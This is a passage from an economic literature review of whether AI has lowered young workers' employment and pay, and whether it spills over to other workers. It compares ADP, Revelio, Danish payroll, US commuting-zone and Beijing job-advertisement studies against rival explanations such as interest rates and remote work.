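They also point out that a general hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group even if employers treat everyone alike. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and for a year nobody is hired or dismissed. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, from 400 people to 300, because the 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them. The group aged 26 to 30 stays at 500, because 100 workers turn 31 and another 100 turn 26.

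Interest rates would produce the pattern in the ADP data if they slowed hiring most in exposed occupations. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty.

In a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used earlier estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI were less sensitive on average, partly because construction is very sensitive and has little exposure to AI. In the August update, controlling for this sensitivity left the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth at 18 points. However, the sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect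 goods-producing industries, so they may be a poor guide to how higher rates affected software companies and consultancies.

The later data are stronger evidence that interest rates aren't the whole explanation. The employment shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, after rates had stabilized and then fallen. The age-group arithmetic applies only to headcounts, so it can't explain lower starting pay for junior workers over 40.

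But Iscenko and Curto Millet are probably right about much of the early decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for changes in each firm's total employment, young workers in the most exposed jobs began to fall behind noticeably only in 2024. They accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the drop before then.

### Remote work

Jobs that people can do from home tend to be jobs that AI can help with. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) report a rank correlation of 0.77 between these two traits across 683 occupations. They argue that remote work makes junior staff less attractive to employers because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly away from colleagues.

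Using 243 million hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, they estimated how one standard deviation more exposure changed the junior share of new hires after 2022:

| | Considered separately | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability for remote work | −1.7 points | −1.4 points |
| AI exposure | −1.3 points | −0.4 points |

The AI effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included both AI and remote work. Places and firms that had actually offered remote work in 2021–2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later. There were no comparable records of which firms adopted AI, so the effect of actual use could be tested only for remote work.

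The same adjustment changes little in the other two studies. In the ADP data, it reduces the relative decline for the most exposed young workers from 18 to 15 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Azar and colleagues found a slightly larger AI effect on starting pay when they controlled for remote work.

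The sharpest conflict is over the pay gap between senior and junior staff, because both sides used starting pay that Revelio had partly estimated. In an appendix, Lambert and Schindler found that the gap widened in occupations suited to remote work, but they found no widening linked to AI once they considered both. Azar and colleagues found that AI exposure lowered junior pay most, and they found no such difference between levels for remote work. One possible reason for the conflict is that Azar and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm and year, in US knowledge industries, while Lambert and Schindler covered four countries and didn't remove changes specific to each firm. Remote work therefore remains a plausible cause of weaker junior hiring, but it doesn't explain the fall in starting pay well.

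### Education and earlier trends

Education is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the relative decline for the most exposed young workers fell from 18 to 9 points. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of about −19 to +3.

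Which estimate is better depends on why graduate jobs did worse. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, employers would have hired fewer of them even without AI, and the smaller estimate is better. If AI replaces the knowledge people learn in college, the control removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is better. Even among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the exposed ones fell behind, so problems among graduates can't be the full explanation.

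Employment in the most and least exposed occupations also followed different trends before ChatGPT. Office work held up well early in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022. The remaining 17 points took exposed occupations below their 2018–2019 position, so the fall was more than a return to normal. But relative employment had also changed a lot before ChatGPT, so the later decline could have happened for reasons unrelated to AI.

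Earlier trends are less of a problem for the pay results, because Azar and colleagues found no systematic difference in pay growth between more and less exposed occupations from 2018 to 2022.

### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Who loses most | When | Does the type of AI use matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Juniors, if it replaces textbook knowledge | After late 2022, growing as firms adopt it | Yes, losses where AI does whole tasks |
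| Interest rates | Young people, as in most hiring slumps | From spring 2022, easing after rates peak | No |
| Remote work | Juniors, who need supervision and training | From 2020–2022, then lasting | No |
| Pandemic schooling | People who studied during the pandemic | As they enter the workforce | No |
| End of the pandemic boom | Recent hires | Until exposed jobs return to their old position | No |
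| **What researchers found** | Jobs: ages 22–25. Starting pay: juniors of all ages | Job ads fell from spring 2022; the jobs gap was still growing in June 2026 | Yes, for young workers' jobs |

Knowing which age groups were affected does little to separate these causes, because almost any slowdown hurts young people first. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also found that exposure was linked to falling employment only among younger workers, which is consistent with most rows of the table.

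The type of AI use is more informative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude conversations to measure how often people in each occupation hand a task over completely and how often they work on it with the chatbot. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10% lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation, and this difference shrank steadily with age. More use of AI as an assistant had no clear association with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers in their forties.

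None of the rival causes would obviously produce this pattern. But occupations in which people hand over whole tasks to AI probably have more standardized work, which employers can also send abroad or give to ordinary software. The evidence from chat records also has the problems of any measure based on one company's users.

AI probably explains part of the decline in young workers' employment since 2024, and a smaller part of the decline before that. Several other causes together could account for much of the total decline, though none fits the whole pattern alone.

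### What this says about spillovers

Both studies estimate gaps between occupations, so neither measures a spillover. The starting-pay estimates also include controls for each city and year, which remove any wage change that a whole city shares.

Spillovers may account for part of the 19% employment gap. Of every 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample, about 570 worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022 and 430 in the rest. By June 2026, the exposed group had lost about 63 workers and the other group had gained about 43. Suppose all 43 would have taken exposed jobs if employers had been hiring. Employment in the less exposed occupations would then have stayed flat without AI, and measured against that flat level, the gap would be 11% instead of 19%. The newcomers would also have competed with the cooks, care aides and others already in those occupations, possibly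 lowering their pay. The payroll data alone can't show how many of the 43 would otherwise have taken exposed jobs.

The evidence on outside options comes closer to a spillover channel, but it mostly concerns workers whose own tasks AI can do, so their losses are not a spillover. These exposed workers moved to new employers less often, and their decisions to leave depended less on pay. Both patterns would be expected if they had fewer good jobs to go to, and could explain how pay fell without layoffs.

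The separation elasticities fell even in the least exposed fifth of the sample, which hints at a broader effect. This is one of the few results that measure a change over time instead of a gap between occupations, so it could include a weakening of outside options across the whole labor market. It could equally reflect the end of the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when workers changed jobs unusually easily. The average exposure score in that fifth was also about 0.4, so these workers are a poor stand-in for people whose jobs AI barely affects.

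The Revelio records follow workers from one occupation to the next, so they could support a better test. Researchers could check whether starting pay fell more in low-exposure occupations whose workers usually move on to exposed jobs.

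## What comparisons between firms and between places show about AI

Unlike comparisons between occupations, studies of firms can show which employers use AI, because they record adoption as well as exposure. Studies of places cover everyone in a local economy, including people whose work AI barely affects, so they can in principle detect spillovers. So far, these studies disagree even on whether AI has raised or lowered employment.

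### Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023

To find firms that first used AI in 2023, a researcher has to know which ones weren't using it in 2022. Eurostat dropped its AI questions that year, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, matches the answers to monthly payroll records up to late 2025.

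Adopters were larger than other firms and employed more people in exposed occupations. The researchers therefore compared each firm with the path it had been on in 2021 and 2022:

adoption gap = adopters' departure from their path − non-adopters' departure from theirs

Suppose a firm had 50 employees at the end of 2022 and had been adding two a year. At that rate, it would have 56 by the end of 2025. If it still has 50, it is 11% below its trend, even though it hasn't dismissed anyone. If similar firms without AI are 3% below their trends, the gap is 8 percentage points.

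The actual gap was about 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. It came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which were about 15% below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. Adopters cut hiring rather than dismissing more people. Their employment was 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below in other occupations, but adoption didn't affect wages.

The main weakness is that each path is based on only two years, when many firms were growing quickly after the pandemic. If adopters had been growing almost 4 percentage points a year faster than they could sustain, and other firms hadn't, the gap would widen steadily, as the real one did, and reach 11% in three years even if AI had no effect. The close fit for both groups before 2023 offers little reassurance, because the researchers fitted the paths to those years. The larger fall in exposed occupations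 is better evidence that AI was involved. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI was the cause, because a firm may decide to buy AI and hire less as part of the same plan.

The wage result could miss a fall in pay across the whole market, because adopters and non-adopters hire from the same pool of workers. If adopters need fewer clerks and the going rate for clerks falls by 2%, both kinds of firm can pay 2% less, leaving no gap in pay between them. However, the adopters that shrank employed too few people to affect total Danish employment, so any market-wide fall in pay they caused was probably small too.

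AI-exposed industries in Denmark lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to AI adoption. The rest arose because exposed industries had more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. A researcher who relied on exposure scores alone would attribute the whole pattern to AI. However, some non-adopters may have been shrinking because competitors that used AI were taking their customers.

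### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, also studied generative AI in Denmark but found almost no effect on employment or pay. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to monthly records of earnings and hours through December 2024.

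Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users at workplaces that didn't encourage them, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After accounting for this earlier difference, the researchers found no change in earnings or hours, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2%. People who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable change in earnings either. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also stayed within 2% of those at other workplaces.

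The workplace comparison is less precise than that 2% suggests, because many people use chatbots without encouragement. About 40% of workers had used them at workplaces with no AI policy, tools or training, and the share was nearly twice as high where employers promoted them. If the effect is proportional to use:

measured gap = effect of full use × (use among adopters − use among non-adopters)

Suppose going from no AI use to universal use would lower hours by 5%. If use is 80% in one group and 40% in the other, the measured gap in hours is 5% × 0.4, or 2%. A study that rules out a gap of more than 2% would therefore still allow an effect of up to 5%.

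Humlum and Vestergaard also consider the missing intercept, meaning any effect that reaches users and non-users alike. They argue that adopters can affect other workers only by changing their own behavior, such as how many people they employ. Since adopters' employment and pay hadn't changed relative to others', spillovers should be small. Two other findings support this. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did about as well as non-users elsewhere, and the 11 occupations' share of the country's hours and earnings stayed at 20%.

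When asked directly, 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. This is weaker evidence, since a billing clerk who gets a smaller raise because insurers have stopped hiring is unlikely to know that AI was the reason.

The argument about spillovers holds only if adopters' employment didn't change, and Bonin and colleagues found that it did. The studies probably disagree because they define adopters differently. One counts firms that reported using AI in 2023, while the other counts workplaces where employees reported in late 2024 that they were encouraged to use chatbots, and by then about 43% of workplaces were encouraging them. The extra year of data doesn't explain the disagreement, because the gap Bonin and colleagues found had already reached about 6% two years after adoption, close to when the other study's data end. The spillover argument also fails if firms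 stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, since non-adopters might do the same.

Chatbot users did move into new occupations more often than non-users, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points more than those of other Danish workers. People often change occupation for better pay, so the 12 points can't all be due to AI. But if chatbots help people enter IT support or office work, they also increase competition for the people already in those jobs.

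### Firms that grow while some of their occupations shrink

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied AI in the United States using data from 2010 to 2023 that largely exclude generative AI. They used online resumes to identify the employees who built AI systems at each firm and what those systems did, then matched the systems to the tasks of the firm's other occupations.

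Firms that are already doing well may be quicker to adopt AI, so Hampole and colleagues used an instrument for adoption based on the growth in AI graduates at the universities where each firm had traditionally recruited. If State Street hires mostly from Boston University and BNY Mellon from Wharton, an increase in AI specialists from Boston University makes AI easier for State Street to adopt. The weak point is that a university that produces more AI specialists may also produce more good programmers, who could help a firm grow in other ways. In an earlier version of the paper, they used an instrument based on the other firms from which each company recruited, and got similar results for occupations.

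An occupation whose tasks were one standard deviation more exposed to its employer's AI lost 14.5% of its share of the firm's jobs over five years. Exposure can be broad, as with a chatbot that handles most of a customer service agent's work, or concentrated in a few tasks, as with software that only files expense reports. When it was concentrated, workers could spend the time saved on the rest of their job, and a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised the occupation's share by 7.5%.

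Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which can make up for a fall in an occupation's share of the firm's jobs. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 employees, including 200 clerks. If the clerks' share falls by 14.5%, from 20% to 17.1%, the insurer needs to grow by 17% to keep all 200. Hampole and colleagues found that, on average, the falling share and the firm's growth nearly canceled out. Within firms, employment in highly paid, exposed occupations fell by about 3% relative to the least exposed. Across the economy, those occupations slightly increased their share of jobs, because they were more common at firms that adopted AI and grew.

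Food preparation workers' share of employment fell even though AI did almost none of their tasks, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly. This looks like a spillover, but a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. If restaurants employ 10 million of an economy's 100 million workers, and total employment grows to 105 million while restaurant employment stays the same, the restaurant share falls from 10% to about 9.5% with no jobs lost. The result also covers only employment, so it doesn't show what happened to cooks' wages.

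### Business taken from rivals

An adopter's growth can come at the expense of its competitors. Suppose two insurers each employ 2,000 claims workers and only one adopts AI:

| | Adopter | Rival | Measured gap | Both firms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter cuts prices and wins customers | +5% | −15% | +20 points | −5% |
| Rival hires displaced workers | −15% | +10% | −25 points | −2.5% |

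In the first row, comparing the two firms would suggest that AI creates jobs, although 200 jobs have disappeared. In the second row, the comparison gives an estimate that has the right sign but is ten times too large.

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) measured this effect for industrial robots, using data on 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 firms bought robots, but they accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. Employment at a typical adopter grew by 10.9% relative to other firms in the same industry, but this comparison alone does not show that robots increased employment overall.

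The researchers then measured how much each firm's products competed with those of robot adopters. Firms in the same main industry often sell different mixes of products, so some of them face more automated rivals than others. When adoption among a firm's competitors was 10 percentage points higher, its employment fell by 2.5%. For the industry as a whole, they estimated the effect of the average level of adoption, 20%:

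gains at adopters + losses at their rivals = 0.7% − 3.9% = −3.2%

(The gains are much smaller than 10.9% mainly because adopters employed only about a fifth of the workers. Large adopters also grew less, and this calculation gives them more weight.)

The 3.2% estimate excludes jobs that cheaper French goods may have created in other industries, so it is not a national effect. Acemoglu and colleagues had no instrument for robot adoption, so some adopters may have been winning customers before they bought robots. The estimate for rivals is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4% to −4.6%. The main results for rivals cover employment and output but not pay, so they don't show whether workers at those firms earned less.

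The same problem affects the growth that Hampole and colleagues found at firms that adopted AI, because they compared firms within the same industry and year. Their instrument can show that AI made a firm grow, but not whether the growth came from new demand or from business taken from competitors.

### What adoption records miss

Estimates of how many firms use AI also vary widely. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms used it between November 2025 and January 2026. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports a figure of 69% for the same months, based on surveys of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Small firms adopt less, so weighting the Census figure by employment raises it to 32%, still far below the executives' figure. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI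 Adoption among Firms*, stress that estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. If many firms counted as non-adopters do use AI, comparing them with adopters understates its effect. The same problem arises in Denmark, where some workers use chatbots without their employers' encouragement.

Payroll records also leave out freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied customers of his employer, Ramp, which manages business expenses. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these firms' spending that went to online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used these marketplaces in the spring of 2022 were not using them three years later.

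Some of that decline would have happened anyway. The sample includes only firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and many freelance projects end within three years. But if an insurer replaces freelance translators with a chatbot, a study of its payroll would find no effect, because the number of people it employs doesn't change. The translators may then look for other work and push down pay in those jobs.

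### US commuting zones from 2000 to 2020

Comparing places partly avoids the problem with rivals, because a local total includes both the firms that gain and the nearby firms that lose. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2024) compares 722 US commuting zones over 2000–2010 and 2010–2020. Its data mostly predate ChatGPT, so the results concern earlier AI.

They had no records of which places used AI. Instead, they identified 19 occupations that need software for machine learning and data analysis, and measured adoption as:

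AI adoption = growth in local AI-related jobs ÷ all local jobs in 2000

The instrument is a shift-share measure that combines each zone's industries in 1980 with the national growth of these jobs in 188 industries. Zones with more predicted AI adoption had worse employment growth relative to their population. The losses were largest among production workers and people without a degree. Employment rose in the best-paid tenth of occupations and in science and technology jobs.

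One objection is that the measure shows where people make AI more than where employers use it. The 19 occupations include web developers, computer programmers and user support specialists. If a San Jose company hires 500 developers to write claims software and an insurer in Toledo installs it, the measure counts San Jose rather than Toledo as the adopter, even if all the lost jobs are in Toledo.

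Bonfiglioli and colleagues got similar results when they counted only data scientists and when they controlled for other information technology. These checks help show that the measure captures more than ordinary computer work. They don't show that AI is used where the data scientists work, because data scientists can also build systems for customers elsewhere.

This mistake should push the estimate upward, because places that produce software have tended to do well. But a technology boom can raise rents and drive out lower-paid people, which would produce the same pattern of gains at the top and losses below without any automation. The instrument doesn't rule this out, because it predicts growth from industries in which technology jobs were expanding. Those industries also have much in common, so the effective number of shocks may be far below 188.

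Huang's estimates for 2010–2021, which use a survey of firms that adopted AI, also show job losses in places with more AI. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both studies compare the same 722 zones over much of the same period, so an unrelated shock could have biased both results. Bonfiglioli and colleagues focus on employment, not wages. They found that manufacturing employment also fell, even though AI-related jobs grew mostly in services, which suggests a possible spillover.

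### The same industry in different states

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, found gains instead. They used the QCEW's near-complete payroll records for 2017–2024 to compare state-by-industry groups, such as the oil industries in Texas and Oklahoma. They scored each group's exposure from its pre-pandemic mix of occupations.

In an article for ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston report that by 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI had raised employment by 3.9% and the wage bill by 4.8%. This implies that average pay per worker rose by about 0.9% (1.048/1.039). In separate data from the American Community Survey, hourly wages rose by 1.0–1.1%. Employment rose by about 4% where AI probably needs a person to work with it, and did not change significantly where AI can work alone.

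Their estimates of output are less consistent. They put the gain at about 10% in the article and at 7% in the paper's abstract. This matters for their conclusion that workers receive only 29 cents of each extra dollar, which they calculate from labor's usual 60% share of output:

0.6 × 4.8% ÷ 10% = 0.29

If output rose 7% and the wage bill still rose 4.8%, workers would receive 41 cents of each added dollar of output. The reported fall in labor's share is five percentage points, but a 4.8% rise in the wage bill and a 10% rise in output would lower a 60% share by about three points, to 57%.

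The timing is a bigger problem, because the gains began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston credit business tools that were already available, such as GitHub Copilot for programmers, and point out that venture capital investment in AI startups rose by 139% that year. But the rise in investment is also a sign of a wider technology boom, which would have helped the same groups. The pandemic had moved much work and shopping online, and few firms were using generative AI. The early gains, at least, probably have another cause, which could also explain some of the later gains if it persisted.

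The study compares groups after removing each year's changes that were common to a whole state or a whole national industry, so state recessions and national industry slumps shouldn't bias its results. A boom could still bias them if it favored the more computerized part of an industry, such as an oil company's headquarters over its wells.

Makridis and Johnston object that the Danish study can't detect benefits that spread through a region, for example when more productive software engineers attract new firms and raise demand for other workers. The criticism is fair, but their own method has a similar limit. If growing technology firms raise barbers' pay throughout Texas in a given year, the control for Texas in that year removes the gain from their estimate.

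Collective bargaining covers about 82% of Danish workers and 12% of Americans, so Danish wages may respond to AI more slowly than American wages. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect even in software development and marketing, where Danish employers have more freedom to set individual pay. However, their estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

### Beijing neighborhoods

The largest estimated fall in wages comes from China. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. It scores 1,383 neighborhoods by the AI exposure of the jobs advertised there in 2018 and compares how advertised pay changed in them around ChatGPT's release. It controls for China's crackdown on technology companies, the recovery from COVID-19 and the slump in real estate.

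| Year | Effect of one standard deviation more exposure, relative to 2022 | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −17.5% | −31% to −2% |
| 2024 | −9.8% | −21% to +3% |

The 2024 estimate and the apparent recovery could both be due to chance, since the intervals overlap so much. With errors this large, the minimum detectable effect for 2023 is about 22%, so a statistically significant estimate is likely to exaggerate the true effect.

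The test for earlier trends is just as imprecise. It showed no significant difference between more and less exposed neighborhoods in 2020 and 2021, but it can't rule out that relative pay in exposed neighborhoods had already fallen by 20% between 2020 and 2022. A second analysis with a shift-share measure gave a fall almost three times as large as the main estimate for 2023 and 2024 combined, but it failed its own test for earlier trends, so it adds little support.

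He and his colleagues also shuffled the exposure scores among neighborhoods 500 times, and only two of the shuffled versions gave a more extreme result than the actual scores. But neighborhoods full of software companies have good and bad years together. Shuffling breaks up those groups of neighborhoods, so it can make a result look more certain than it is.

Neighborhoods are also too small to be separate labor markets. A programmer can commute to many parts of Beijing, so pay for the same job shouldn't differ by 17.5% between neighborhoods for long. Composition bias more likely explains much of the fall, because average advertised pay drops when better-paid jobs become a smaller share of the advertisements. The share of highly skilled jobs rose in exposed neighborhoods, so the shift would have to be among those jobs, for example from senior engineers to junior ones.

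The paper's other wage estimates raise doubts about the data. In one regression, an increase of one standard deviation in education is associated with an increase of 1.7 in the logarithm of pay, which would make pay more than five times as high. Either the units or the model is wrong. The Beijing result is therefore weak evidence that generative AI lowered pay, and much weaker evidence that it lowered it by 17.5%.

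### Workers whose own jobs AI barely affects

None of these studies isolates the wages of unexposed workers:

| Study | Kind of AI | Result for pay | Closest evidence on less exposed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonin and colleagues | Mostly generative | No response at adopters | Their employment at adopters was 7% below trend |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Generative | No average effect above 2% | Non-users' earnings, but only in exposed occupations |
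| Hampole and colleagues | Mostly earlier | Main results cover jobs | Food preparation lost share of employment |
| Bonfiglioli and colleagues | Earlier | Main results cover jobs | Employment fell most among production and less-educated workers |
| Johnston and Makridis | Both | Hourly pay up 1.0–1.1% | None separate from exposed workers |
| He and colleagues | Generative | Advertised pay down 17.5%, then 9.8% | None separate from exposed workers |

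The most suggestive result for generative AI is the 7% shortfall in jobs at Danish firms that adopted it, because the shortfall is in occupations that AI affects less. A firm that stops expanding its claims department may also need fewer cleaners and canteen staff. But the result covers only jobs at the adopting firms, and workers in these occupations may have found equally well-paid work elsewhere. Denmark's payroll records could show whether they did.
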